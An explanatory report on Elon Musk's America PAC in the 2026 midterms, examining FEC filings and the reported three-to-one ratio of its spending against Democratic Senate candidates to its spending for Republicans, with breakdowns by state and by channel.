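# America PAC's spending against Democrats in the 2026 US Senate races

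## America PAC and how outside election spending is reported

America PAC is a US political committee that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in 2024 and still funds. It ran a door-knocking operation for Donald Trump's presidential campaign that year, did little after the spring of 2025, and came back in August 2026 to help Republicans in the November 3 midterm elections, in which they lost control of both houses of Congress. By October, the group had reportedly spent about three dollars attacking Democratic Senate candidates for every dollar supporting their Republican opponents. That ratio is based on how America PAC itself labels its spending in its reports to the government.

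### Super PACs and independent expenditures

America PAC is a super PAC, a kind of committee that dates from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, super PACs emerged from a later case, *SpeechNow*, and decisions by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes campaign finance reports. A super PAC may take contributions of any size and spend any amount to elect or defeat federal candidates. It may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors. Its formal name, used in the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)*, is "independent expenditure only political committee".

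An independent expenditure pays for a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and is not coordinated with a candidate, a campaign or a party. According to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*, there is no limit on the amount, and the campaign that benefits does not have to report it. The legal wording on coordination is broad, and the FEC's instructions for the reporting form (2016) rule out spending made in "cooperation, consultation or concert" with a candidate, or at a candidate's request or suggestion. The committee's treasurer certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was not coordinated.

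Much of what a super PAC pays for falls outside the definition of an independent expenditure. Salaries, databases and consultants are operating expenses and aren't tied to a named candidate. America PAC's accounts for 2025, a year without a general election for Congress, are an extreme case. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.2 million in spending for the year, including $37.4 million in operating costs and $12.7 million in "other disbursements", which include money for non-federal purposes. Independent expenditures were $87,134, less than 0.2% of the total. The proportions were very different in the 2026 campaign, but a ratio of attack to support spending still covers only the part of the budget that names a candidate.

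### What a 24- or 48-hour report contains

Committees file full reports at set intervals, often too late for voters to learn who paid for an ad before they vote, so independent expenditures must be reported sooner. Up to and including the 20th day before an election, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours, and again each time it spends another $10,000. After that day, which was October 14 for the 2026 midterms, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The deadline runs from when the ad or leaflet reaches the public, regardless of when it was paid for, and the threshold counts contracts as well as money already paid.

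For each item, the committee gives the payee's name and address, the date the material went out, the amount and the purpose. It also names the candidate, the office and the state, gives a running total for that race, and marks whether the money supported or opposed the candidate. The FEC's *48-hour reports* illustrates this with an invented committee, Delian PAC, which reports one payment to support Martha Washington and another to oppose Frances Jones in the same Virginia congressional primary. A group that wants Washington to win can spend under either label, because the label describes the message rather than the goal. The committee chooses the label, and if a leaflet praises one candidate and attacks the other, it has to pick one label or split the cost.

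The FEC requires a committee to list every independent expenditure in these reports again in its next regular report, so adding the two together counts the same money twice. Amounts may also be estimates, which the FEC tells committees to enter when they do not yet know the cost and to correct after payment. Committees give a short description of each expenditure's purpose in their own words, so any division of the spending into digital advertising, direct mail and canvassing depends on how America PAC described its bills.

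### From the 2024 campaign to the return in 2026

Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, according to a New York Times count reported in *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). America PAC worked mainly on turnout in that campaign, sending people to knock on doors and get likely Trump voters to the polls. Musk then joined the new administration to run the so-called Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting task force.

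Musk kept giving to America PAC for a few months. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) lists cash gifts from him of $4.2 million on February 18, $4 million on February 28, $5.5 million on March 19 and $3.25 million on April 11, among others. The committee took in $45.3 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $47.4 million.

In May 2025, weeks after a costly loss in a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Musk said of political spending, "I'm going to do a lot less in the future," and "I think I've done enough." He added that he would spend again if he saw a reason to (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*), a qualification that most retellings leave out.

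For the rest of that year Musk kept his word, at least with America PAC. Its receipts for July to December fell to $2.9 million. Only $1.15 million of this was cash from Musk, in two payments. Nearly all the rest was in-kind contributions, meaning bills that he or an entity he controls had paid on the group's behalf. The group ended the year with $275,108 in the bank. Its contributions for all of 2025 came to $48.2 million, of which donors other than Musk gave a total of $7,812.

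Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025 over the president's domestic policy bill, but the two had largely made up by the autumn. His first large gift of 2026 was $10 million in January to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, who unsuccessfully sought the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky. America PAC became active again in August. CBS News's *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending* reports that the PAC disclosed the spending in early September and that most of the money went to races in Texas and Maine. The total was $800,475.74 across 44 expenditures, ranging from $500 in a New Jersey House race to $123,000 for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections*.

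### Musk's donations in the 2026 cycle

The scale of Musk's donations became public on October 12, days before a filing deadline. He had given more than $276 million since July, the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (ABC News, 2026), and an America PAC spokesperson confirmed the numbers. The largest part, $158 million, went to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. America PAC received $76 million, and Lone Star Liberty PAC, which supports Paxton, received $10 million.

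The $158 million was also aimed at Texas. The Senate Leadership Fund passed the same amount on to Texas PAC, which was backing Paxton. *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton* (Birenbaum and Serrano, 2026) describes how the fund dominated the state's airwaves with ads for him. None of this counts as spending by America PAC, and the three-to-one ratio does not include it.

On October 22 Bloomberg reported another gift to America PAC, almost exactly the same size as the one already known. *Musk’s Mind-Blowing Cash Splurge to Rescue Trump Revealed* (van Brugen, 2026) gives the amount as $77 million, while other outlets rounded it to $76 million. The two gifts are separate, since Musk gave the first between July and September and the second in the first two weeks of October. The cycle total supports this. By October 14 Musk had given America PAC about $216 million since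 the start of 2025. The 2025 accounts show $48 million of that, and the two large gifts add $153 million, which leaves about $15 million for the first half of 2026. If the two were one gift, the group would have had to collect more than $90 million in those six months, before it had reported any midterm spending.

Musk sent America PAC a further $37.8 million in two instalments in the last weeks of the campaign, and another $3.1 million in kind just after the election. Porter (2026), citing CNBC's reading of the filings, reports in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* that the group also refunded him $20 million after the vote. On those figures, his net cash and in-kind support for the group over the two years was about $237 million.

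| Period | Musk's gifts to America PAC | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $48.2 million | America PAC's own reports |
| January to June 2026 | about $15 million | what remains of the $216 million total |
| July to September 2026 | $76 million | ABC News |
| October 1 to 14, 2026 | about $77 million | van Brugen |
| After October 14, 2026 | $37.8 million in cash and $3.1 million in kind, less a $20 million refund | Porter |

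Totals for all of Musk's giving vary more, mostly because they differ in scope. Mesa counts $445.6 million through October 14, excluding groups that do not file with the FEC. The New York Times counted $474 million for the same federal period because it added state records and filings with the tax authorities; gifts to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin make up about $16 million of the gap. In December the last federal reports added some $41 million to each count. Bloomberg's total became $486 million, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and CNBC reported $515 million. Based on the arithmetic, neither total appears to subtract the $20 million refund.

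All of these counts are probably too low, because Musk also made "dark money" donations, which go to groups that need not name their donors, so counts of public filings miss them. He was by far the largest donor of the cycle on any of the counts. The next largest, Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, gave $150 million. According to Stanciuc, only Michael Bloomberg has spent more in a single cycle, when he ran for president in 2020.

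### The sense in which America PAC is AI-funded

Nearly all of America PAC's money comes from Musk, who founded and controls xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. That is the group's only link to xAI. Musk donates personally or through another of his entities, United States of America Inc., and America PAC's 2025 reports list his occupation as chief executive of SpaceX.

America PAC's website lists six "key values": secure borders, sensible spending, safe cities, a fair justice system, free speech and self-protection. AI is not among them. The posts displayed under secure borders are about asylum rulings and deportations, and the PAC advertises for staff to work on voter registration and turnout. This sets it apart from the AI-policy super PACs, which AI companies, executives and investors fund to shape AI law.

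Musk owns an AI company and so has a stake in AI policy. A photograph accompanying MPR News' *Elon Musk becomes biggest known donor in midterms for Republicans* (2026) shows him outside the White House on September 29 with Trump, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, after a meeting on artificial intelligence. But he had broader reasons to want a Republican Congress. Democrats were promising to investigate his businesses and his time in government, and van Brugen notes that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company all face federal regulation, as would the merger of Tesla and SpaceX that he was planning. His ownership of an AI company is not enough to show that America PAC has an AI agenda. That would take evidence about the content of the group's ads or about what Musk asked for in return.

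### The case for the spending and the Democrats' reply

Andrew Romeo, America PAC's spokesperson, defended the donations as a way for Republicans to get their message out and have "a fighting chance to defy history", a reference to American voters' tendency to punish the president's party at midterms. Lauren French of Senate Majority PAC, the Democrats' counterpart to the Senate Leadership Fund, responded that Republicans were "hoping to buy these elections" to make up for unpopular candidates, an unpopular president and an unpopular economy. James Talarico, the Democrat running against Paxton, said of his own race, "This Senate seat doesn't belong to Elon Musk."

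Republicans already had what the Associated Press called "a gaping financial advantage" across the country, so Romeo's argument, which sounds like an underdog's, was wrong about the party's finances. It fits Texas better. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter and Paxton raised $18 million, so Paxton would have had far less to spend than his opponent without outside groups. Groups on his side accounted for about $239 million of advertising.

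After the Republican defeat, Musk told a New York Times conference that he felt "pretty foolish about having spent so much money" with so little to show for it, but said "maybe it would have been much worse without that."

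## The three-to-one ratio in the federal filings

Three to one is a plausible ratio of opposition to support in America PAC's October Senate spending, but the evidence is indirect because most published totals for the group combine the two. In Texas, its largest race, the group split its money evenly between them at the end of August and seems to have shifted toward attacks within days. The way the group records its spending could also produce a three-to-one ratio even if pure attack ads made up only half the total. That ratio would have been ordinary for 2026, since outside groups on both sides of the closest Senate races spent in roughly the same proportion.

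### Calculating the ratio

The ratio comes from the Senate general election entries in America PAC's 24- and 48-hour reports. It is the total marked "oppose" for Democrats divided by the total marked "support" for Republicans. It excludes House races, which appear in the same reports. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on October 5, is 46 pages long, and its first eight entries are all for House candidates.

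The filings make it easy to count the same money more than once, because they list each expenditure beside a running total of everything the group has spent on that race during the year, whichever candidate it named. The October 5 report has three entries for printed material about David Valadao, a Republican congressman from California. Two are for $28,001.36 and one is for $8,565, but all three show the same running total of $264,407.87. Adding up the running totals would triple the group's spending on that race.

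Amended reports cause a similar problem, since a committee corrects a filing by submitting a new version of it. Guardrails Action's *Musk Money Watch*, an online tracker from a group campaigning against Musk's political spending, avoids this by using only the latest version of each filing. Its table lists the running total for each race and names the candidate America PAC supported in a column headed "To elect". Money spent attacking Talarico in Texas therefore appears as money to elect Paxton. This is a sensible way to show how much America PAC spent on a race, but readers can't calculate the ratio from it.

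### From the first filing to late October

America PAC filed its first midterm report, which listed 44 items totaling $800,475.74, on the evening of September 2. Martinez (2026), a reporter for NOTUS, found that the report covered August 18 to 31, plus two outlays planned for September 10, and that more than $700,000 was for Senate races. In Texas, the group's spending was split one to one, with about $123,000 supporting Paxton and another $123,000 opposing Talarico, according to the Washington Examiner.

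America PAC labeled half of its Texas spending "oppose" in the filing, but Martinez reported the full amount, over $247,000, as money "to support" Paxton. That description is fair about whom the money was meant to help, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the PAC had spent nothing on attacks in Texas.

The same may be true of Maine, where Martinez reported $170,000 for Susan Collins, the Republican senator. The largest single item in the filing was $123,000, so the Maine money must have been at least two items, possibly another even pair. In New Hampshire, the group had spent more than $90,000 on material opposing Chris Pappas, who had not yet won the Democratic primary.

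The balance in Texas seems to have changed within days. Early in September, the Texas Tribune reported that America PAC had spent $1.4 million against Talarico on digital media and printing. On September 11, WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026) reported nearly $2.4 million in combined spending to support Paxton and oppose Talarico. The $12 million in the headline is the spending of two large Republican PACs. One of them, Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc., had just put $10 million into the race, so the $2.4 million looks like America PAC's running total.

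If at least $1.4 million of the $2.4 million opposed Talarico, then at most $1 million supported Paxton, and the Texas ratio had risen from 1 to at least 1.4 in about ten days. This inference depends on the Tribune's figure, and the true ratio could have been lower if the Tribune merged the two labels, as Martinez did.

By October 29, America PAC had spent $58 million in seven Senate races, including $33.7 million in Texas, according to *Republicans spending $694M to stop Democrats in these 7 key Senate races* (Cameron, 2026), an analysis of FEC filings for Newsweek. The Texas spending in the first filing was less than 1% of that state's October total, so the even split in August is weak evidence about the ratio in October.

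Cameron describes the $33.7 million as "supporting Paxton's campaign". If all of it was labeled "support", the three-to-one ratio is wrong. America PAC's other spending in the seven states came to $24.3 million, so even if all of that paid for attacks on Democrats, the ratio of opposition to support would be about 0.7 to one.

The $33.7 million much more likely combines the two labels, as the September reports did. America PAC had been paying for material against Talarico since August. *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026), a critical account of the group's advertising published on election day, also found its spending "especially focused on attacking" Democratic Senate candidates in Texas, Ohio and Michigan. If the ratio across the seven states was three to one, America PAC spent $43.5 million of the $58 million against Democrats and $14.5 million for Republicans. The public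 totals are compatible with that division, but also with a ratio of two to one or four to one.

### How labelling affects the ratio

America PAC often split one bill between two candidates. In 2024 it worked in Alaska's House race, where the Republican Nick Begich was running against the Democrat Mary Peltola, who became her party's Senate nominee two years later. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024) of October 9 lists $53,858 of digital media in two entries of $26,929, one naming Begich and the other naming Peltola. Its October 15 report lists printing and postage the same way, in two entries of $22,059.59. The running total for the race rose by $88,238.36 between the two reports, exactly four times $22,059.59, so the group had probably sent two mailings at the same price and split both.

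The matching sums for Paxton and Talarico in August 2026 look like the same practice, but America PAC did not follow it in every race. In the report of October 5, 2026, the first seven entries for printing or postage, which total $107,978, all name Republicans, and none is followed by a matching entry for the Democrat. The report's first entry for digital media, $41,204.11, names Matt Dunlap, the Democrat in Maine's second congressional district. In these House races, the group seems to have used mail to support Republicans and digital ads to attack Democrats.

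None of these entries is for canvassers' wages. Every entry in the first 2026 filing was for "printing". Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard as *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms*, took this to mean items such as postcards, door hangers, yard signs and literature for canvassers. So there is good evidence that America PAC sometimes split the cost of printed material and digital ads evenly, but not that it regularly did the same for door-knocking.

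Under 11 CFR 106.1, a committee that spends on behalf of more than one federal candidate must divide the cost according to the benefit each can reasonably expect. For printed or broadcast material, the division is based on the share of space or time each candidate gets. This rule is awkward to apply to a leaflet that helps one candidate by attacking the other, and an even split is convenient when the leaflet gives them about equal space.

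The choice of label can greatly affect the ratio. Suppose a committee spends $1 million on canvassing, where staff praise the Republican and criticize the Democrat at each door, and another $1 million on ads that only attack the Democrat. The table shows the ratio in this example under each label for the canvassing.

| Label for the canvassing | Opposing the Democrat | Supporting the Republican | Ratio |
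|---|---|---|---|
| All "support" | $1 million | $1 million | 1 to 1 |
| Split evenly | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | 3 to 1 |
| All "oppose" | $2 million | $0 | none, as nothing is labelled "support" |

The voters would get the same visits and see the same ads in all three cases.

More generally, if a committee splits a share *s* of its spending evenly between support and attacks and spends the rest on attacks, the ratio of attacks to support is 2/*s* − 1. The ratio is 1 when the committee splits everything, 3 when it splits half and 7 when it splits a quarter. It is sensitive to small changes in *s*, rising from 3 to 4 if the split share falls from 50% to 40%.

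Under this formula, a three-to-one ratio would mean that America PAC spent $29 million of its $58 million on evenly split material and the other $29 million on attack ads. If the group instead labelled all its mail as support and all its digital ads as opposition, as it appears to have done in the House entries of October 5, the same ratio would mean $14.5 million of mail and $43.5 million of digital attacks. The ratio alone therefore cannot show how the group divided its money between channels.

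Turnout ads further complicate the ratio because some of them were also attacks. Mesa describes America PAC as focused on getting Republicans to vote, though most of its budget went on attacks. Ecarma describes Michigan ads that pressed people to vote in order to stop Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee. Such an ad names only the Democrat, so its cost belongs under "oppose", even though its purpose is to get Republicans to the polls.

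### Whether three to one was unusual

Cameron's analysis covers all outside groups in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, Ohio and Texas, the seven states where polls showed a tossup. It excludes spending by the parties themselves and "electioneering communications", which are ads that mention a candidate without openly urging a vote for or against them. Groups on the Republican side had spent $693.6 million opposing Democrats and $245.4 million supporting Republicans, or 2.8 to one. Groups on the Democratic side had spent $399.3 million opposing Republicans and $128.7 million supporting Democrats, or 3.1 to one.

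Democratic groups spent a slightly larger share of their money on attacks, 76% compared with 74% for Republican groups. But Republican groups had far more money, so they spent about $1.70 attacking Democrats for every dollar that Democratic groups spent attacking Republicans.

America PAC's $58 million was about 6% of the $939 million Republican total, too small a share to account for the pattern. Without it, the other groups' ratio of attack to support spending would be between 2.6 to one, if America PAC spent everything on attacks, and 3.7 to one, if it spent everything on support. If America PAC spent at three to one, the ratio for the others would still be 2.8 to one.

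The ratio varied more between states than between parties. Cameron gives the full figures for Maine, and those for Texas can be calculated from other numbers in the article. Republican-side spending in Texas had passed $300 million, of which $207.6 million opposed Talarico, so more than $92.4 million supported Paxton. Total outside spending in the state was $412.5 million, so the Democratic side spent less than $112.5 million.

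| Races, to October 29 | Against the Democrat | For the Republican | Ratio | Against the Republican | For the Democrat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | $693.6 million | $245.4 million | 2.8 | $399.3 million | $128.7 million | 3.1 |
| Maine | $63.3 million | $7.5 million | 8.4 | $32.3 million | $10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Texas | $207.6 million | over $92.4 million | below 2.3 | under $89.6 million | $22.9 million | below 4 |

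In all seven races, groups spent more on opposing candidates than on supporting their rivals. Cameron also notes that outside groups spent over nine times as much opposing Talarico as supporting him. That ratio compares spending by opposite sides, so it mostly reflects how much richer the Republican groups were and is little evidence of how any of them divided its budget.

The seven-state average is an imperfect benchmark for America PAC because 58% of the group's money in these states went to Texas, where the ratio was low. Outside Texas, the Republican side's ratio was more than 3.1 to one. A group that divided its money between Texas and the other six states as America PAC did, and matched the Republican average in each area, would have had a ratio of about 2.6 to one. At three to one, America PAC would have been a little more negative than its allies, with 75% of its money going into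 attacks, compared with about 72% for this hypothetical group.

The obvious group to compare with America PAC is the Senate Leadership Fund, which had the same main donor. Lim (2026) writes in *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage* that Musk's gift to the fund could be the largest in American history. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which compiles FEC filings through November 13, puts the fund's spending at $345.1 million in 14 decided races, about four times America PAC's total. That figure combines support and opposition, so the fund's overall ratio can't be calculated from it.

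More is known about Texas PAC, which received from the fund an amount equal to Musk's $158 million. In September, Texas PAC made five expenditures of over $20 million each, three opposing Talarico and two supporting Paxton. By October 29 it had spent $112 million against Talarico, and its spending on the race totaled $181.9 million, according to PaidForPolitics. That leaves at most $69.9 million in support of Paxton, so the ratio of opposing to supporting spending was at least 1.6 to one. MAGA Inc. split its first $10 million in the state evenly between positive advertising for Paxton and attacks on Talarico.

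### Two totals for America PAC's spending

Published totals for America PAC's spending differ by a factor of two. Ecarma wrote on November 3 that America PAC had disclosed more than $171 million in spending. PaidForPolitics counts $86.7 million in general-election races with a declared winner. A three-to-one ratio would imply about $128 million in attacks based on the larger total and $65 million based on the smaller one, but neither figure would be right.

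The two sources seem to describe the same campaign. Ecarma counts more than 40 races and PaidForPolitics counts 42, so a different selection of contests is unlikely to explain the gap of more than $84 million. Undecided races cannot fully explain it either. All groups together had spent only $31.8 million in races without a declared winner, so even if America PAC had spent all of that, over $50 million would remain unexplained.

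The $171 million is most likely everything the group had spent since January 2025, including costs other than independent expenditures. Ecarma gives it alongside the $216 million that Musk had contributed over the same cycle. America PAC spent $50.2 million in 2025, almost none of it on independent expenditures. That would leave about $121 million for 2026, which the roughly $168 million Musk had given the group that year by October 14 would easily cover.

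PaidForPolitics' count would then leave out about $34 million of the $121 million. A little may have gone to undecided races, but most probably paid for staff, data and other operating costs. Mesa reports that America PAC built a field campaign in Texas that the party relied on to turn out its voters, and such a campaign has many costs that are not attributed to any candidate.

The gap between total spending and independent expenditures varies widely between super PACs. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026), a table of spending in 2025, lists $206,071 in total spending for People for Integrity in Government, including $205,383 in independent expenditures. Law Enforcement for a Safer America PAC spent $2.7 million, but only $213,880 of that went to independent expenditures.

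If the $171 million figure is America PAC's total spending, it involves no mistake. It could also come from counting the same spending in both rapid and regular reports, since it is very close to twice $86.7 million. But on election day the latest regular reports covered spending only through October 14, so anything the group spent in the last three weeks would have appeared just once. Reaching $171 million by double counting would therefore have required a further mistake, such as adding amended reports to the originals.

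The $86.7 million is therefore the better measure of what America PAC spent for or against named candidates, but it is too broad for the Senate ratio because it includes House races. The closest published figure is Cameron's $58 million, which covers seven Senate contests up to October 29 and is about a third of the $171 million. The ratio does not cover the rest, which paid for House races, other Senate contests and operating costs that are not labeled as supporting or opposing a candidate.

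## The Senate races, and the split between digital advertising, mail and canvassing

America PAC spent money on at least seven Senate races in 2026, but more than half of its spending for or against named candidates went to Texas, where it spent seven dollars opposing James Talarico for every dollar supporting Ken Paxton. Most of that money probably paid for door-knocking and printed material rather than online ads. By about mid-October, the group had spent nearly five times as much on canvassing as on digital media and text messages.

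### The seven races

America PAC's first midterm filing, which covers the second half of August, shows spending in all seven races. Wheeler's *Here’s Where Elon Spent His First Burst Of Midterm Money* names the Republican the PAC backed in each race. Martinez's *Elon Musk’s super PAC dumped $800K Into battleground races in August* (2026) gives amounts for the largest ones.

| State | Republican | Democrat | First filing (August) | Later total |
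|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Paxton | Talarico | $247,595, split evenly between the two labels | $47.3 million: $5.9 million for Paxton, $41.4 million against Talarico |
| Maine | Collins | nominee changed during the campaign | $170,000 | part of $24.3 million |
| Ohio | Husted | Brown | $105,000 | part of $24.3 million |
| Michigan | Rogers | El-Sayed | part of about $100,000 | part of $24.3 million |
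| Iowa | Hinson | Turek | part of about $100,000 | part of $24.3 million |
| Alaska | Sullivan | Peltola | part of about $100,000 | part of $24.3 million |
| New Hampshire | Sununu | Pappas | over $90,000, against Pappas | outside the $24.3 million |

The $100,000 for Michigan, Iowa and Alaska is the filing's total minus spending on the other four Senate races and the nearly $90,000 that Martinez counted for House races. America PAC had spent the $24.3 million by October 29 in the six tossup states other than Texas, according to Newsweek's analysis.

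Kansas was one of the seven states Newsweek listed but was not in the August filing, so America PAC may have entered that race later. North Carolina and Georgia were in neither the list nor the filing. The filing could not have included their Senate races, because the seven Senate and eight House races that Martinez and Wheeler describe make up all 15 contests counted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk boosts GOP spending advantage with return as 2026 juggernaut*.

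In New Hampshire, America PAC reported spending more than $90,000 on material opposing Pappas, though Wheeler describes the group as spending to support Sununu. A list of the Republicans it backed is therefore a poor guide to whether it labeled its spending as support or opposition. Outside groups spent $66.8 million on the state's House and Senate general elections combined, compared with $116.2 million in Alaska and $166.4 million in Maine, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026).

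Maine is the hardest race to follow because the Democrats changed their nominee. America PAC's running total for the race combines its spending against both nominees, and only the individual entries show which nominee each expense targeted.

America PAC's priorities also seem to have changed during the campaign. In August, Maine was its second-largest Senate race by spending, and Michigan was among the smallest. By election day, Ecarma named Texas, Ohio and Michigan as the states where the group concentrated its attacks on Democrats.

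The timing makes sense for Michigan, where Abdul El-Sayed had just narrowly beaten Representative Haley Stevens in the August Democratic primary. Fortune (2026) reported that opponents had spent nearly $70 million against El-Sayed in that contest and that Democrats were struggling to unite behind him. Mike Rogers had lost the state's 2024 Senate race by fewer than 20,000 votes. Republicans therefore saw an opening in a state where they had not won a Senate race since 1994.

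### Texas

The most detailed breakdown of America PAC's spending in a Senate race is for Texas. PaidForPolitics' *Texas Senate 2026* (2026) uses FEC filings through November 9 to separate each group's spending for one candidate from its spending against the other. These are the six largest spenders on Paxton's side.

| Group | For Paxton | Against Talarico | Ratio of attacks to support |
|---|---|---|---|
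| Texas PAC | $69.7 million | $112.2 million | 1.6 |
| America PAC | $5.9 million | $41.4 million | 7.0 |
| MAGA Inc. | $7.5 million | $30.1 million | 4.0 |
| Defend US PAC | $2.6 million | $10.5 million | 4.0 |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $1.8 million | $10.1 million | 5.6 |
| No Going Back PAC | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | 1.0 |
| All 30 groups on Paxton's side | $92.9 million | $214.7 million | 2.3 |

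Of the six, America PAC had the highest ratio of opposition spending to support spending. It accounted for 19% of all outside spending against Talarico but only 6% of outside spending for Paxton. The other groups on Paxton's side had a combined ratio of 2.0. Lone Star Rising PAC, a Democratic group and the largest spender on Talarico's side, also spent mostly on opposition, with $31.2 million against Paxton and $4.5 million for Talarico.

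In August, America PAC's Texas spending was split evenly between supporting Paxton and opposing his opponent, but by the end most of it was labeled as opposition. If every dollar labeled as support came from an evenly split bill, those bills totaled $11.8 million, a quarter of the PAC's Texas spending, and the other three quarters was labeled only as opposition.

MAGA Inc. changed in the same way. It split its first $10 million evenly, then spent about $27.6 million more in the race, of which only about $2.5 million supported Paxton.

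One possible reason is that Texas PAC was already promoting Paxton. It paid for three quarters of the outside support he received, so another positive message from America PAC may have seemed less useful than another attack. Paxton's campaign could not have funded much of either on this scale, because it had raised $22.3 million by October 14, less than half of what America PAC spent on the race. Talarico had raised $146.3 million.

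PaidForPolitics's Texas total for America PAC is $13.6 million higher than Newsweek's, whose count ended 11 days earlier. If the two counts are otherwise comparable, new spending can't explain all of the difference. Newsweek had already found more than $300 million in spending on the Republican side in Texas, and PaidForPolitics found $307.7 million, so all the Republican groups together added less than $8 million. Newsweek's figure for America PAC was therefore probably at least about $6 million too low, and so was its seven-state total of $58 million.

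With the new Texas figures, America PAC's ratio of attack to support spending across all seven states would be almost exactly three to one if it split its $24.3 million in the other six evenly. Ecarma's description of Ohio and Michigan suggests that it spent more on attacks there, so its final Senate ratio was probably above three to one.

### How other Republican groups divided their money

America PAC spent $86.7 million for or against candidates in decided races, 55% of it in Texas. It spent the remaining $39.4 million on 41 contests, an average of less than $1 million each. Few Republican groups that worked nationally spent so large a share of their money on one state.

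Americans for Prosperity Action, the super PAC of the network backed by the industrialist Charles Koch, contrasts most clearly with America PAC. It spent more overall but is not among the seven largest Republican-side groups in Texas, so it spent at most $3.7 million there. According to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)*, its largest items were $15.2 million for Rogers in Michigan, $12.7 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio and $11.9 million against El-Sayed. It also spent a larger share of its money supporting candidates, with $57.8 million for Republicans and $47.1 million against Democrats.

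A smaller campaign by AFP Action had similar priorities. The Washington Examiner's *Koch-affiliated AFP Action launches seven-figure midterm ad campaign targeting five Senate races* lists $1.5 million each for digital ads in Michigan and Ohio, $850,000 in New Hampshire, $750,000 in Iowa and $700,000 in Alaska. All five states are in America PAC's first filing, which also included Texas and Maine, the two states with the largest totals.

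The Senate Leadership Fund had enough money to prioritize several states. Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* (2026) puts the fund's spending against Brown at $80.3 million by late October, nearly twice what America PAC spent against Talarico. Campaigns & Elections' *5 Ad Buys Worth Watching This Cycle* reported that the fund had committed $51 million to Michigan before the autumn campaign began. Axios' *The 2026 midterms spending explosion has begun* (2026) reported that it had pledged $42 million in Maine by February. The fund's Texas money went through Texas PAC, which accounts for about 35% of what the two groups spent in decided races.

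MAGA Inc. is harder to classify. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) puts its total spending at about $471 million, of which the $37.7 million it spent in Texas is only 8%. But the group is not among the ten largest spenders on PaidForPolitics' scorecard of decided races, where the tenth-largest spent $72.5 million. Most of the $471 million must therefore have gone to other uses, such as grants to allied groups. More than half of what MAGA Inc. spent directly for or against candidates in those races went to Texas, making it about as concentrated as America PAC on that measure.

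Both groups focused on Texas after the party asked for help there. In the weeks before America PAC's first filing, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, urged Trump to get involved in the race. Thune warned that the party's Senate campaign committees couldn't afford to spend heavily in the state's expensive media markets, Wheeler reported. By September the party's control of the Senate depended on holding Texas, and Republicans spent $122 million there that month, according to *Thune, Senate GOP rain cash on Texas to boost Ken Paxton* (Birenbaum, 2026).

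America PAC was a much smaller part of the Republican effort in Ohio and Michigan, even though both were also among its main targets. In Ohio, outside groups had spent $168.8 million against Brown and $67.8 million for Jon Husted by late October. Even if America PAC had put its entire $24.3 million for the six other states into Ohio, it would have paid for only about a tenth of the combined total.

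### Canvassing and digital advertising

Musk had planned the 2026 campaign around canvassing. According to Martinez, The New York Times reported in July that he had authorized America PAC to spend up to $120 million on a new field program. Wheeler describes a plan to combine door-knocking with digital advertising and direct mail to reach conservatives who usually skip midterms.

AiSeek's *Musk’s Republican-aligned political donations reach at least $445 million* (2026), an automated news digest, reports heavy spending on canvassing. AiSeek's Japanese edition puts spending since August at $43.2 million for canvassing and $8.8 million for digital media and texting. It also reports that America PAC spent $43 million in the first two weeks of October and ended that period with $46.5 million in cash.

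An automated digest is a weak source, and this one makes at least one mistake by adding Musk's $77 million gift of early October to a $445 million total that already included it. But its figure for America PAC's remaining cash on October 14, $46.5 million, is consistent with other evidence. Musk had given the group about $216 million since the start of 2025, and it began that year with roughly $2 million. If $46.5 million was left, the group had spent about $172 million, close to the more than $171 million that Ecarma reported. The digest therefore seems to have copied the cash figure correctly from a real filing, which makes its figures for canvassing and digital media more credible. The match is also good evidence that the $171 million was America PAC's total spending.

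By these figures, America PAC spent roughly $121 million in 2026 up to mid-October. A little over a third went to canvassing and about 7% to digital media and texting. The other $69 million covered mail, printing, staff, data and everything else.

However, America PAC spent more on turnout than on canvassing alone. Zapler (2026) reported in *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* that the group designed its September ads to motivate Republicans, not to persuade undecided voters. If the mail had the same goal, nearly all of America PAC's campaign was aimed at turnout, and canvassing was its most expensive identified part.

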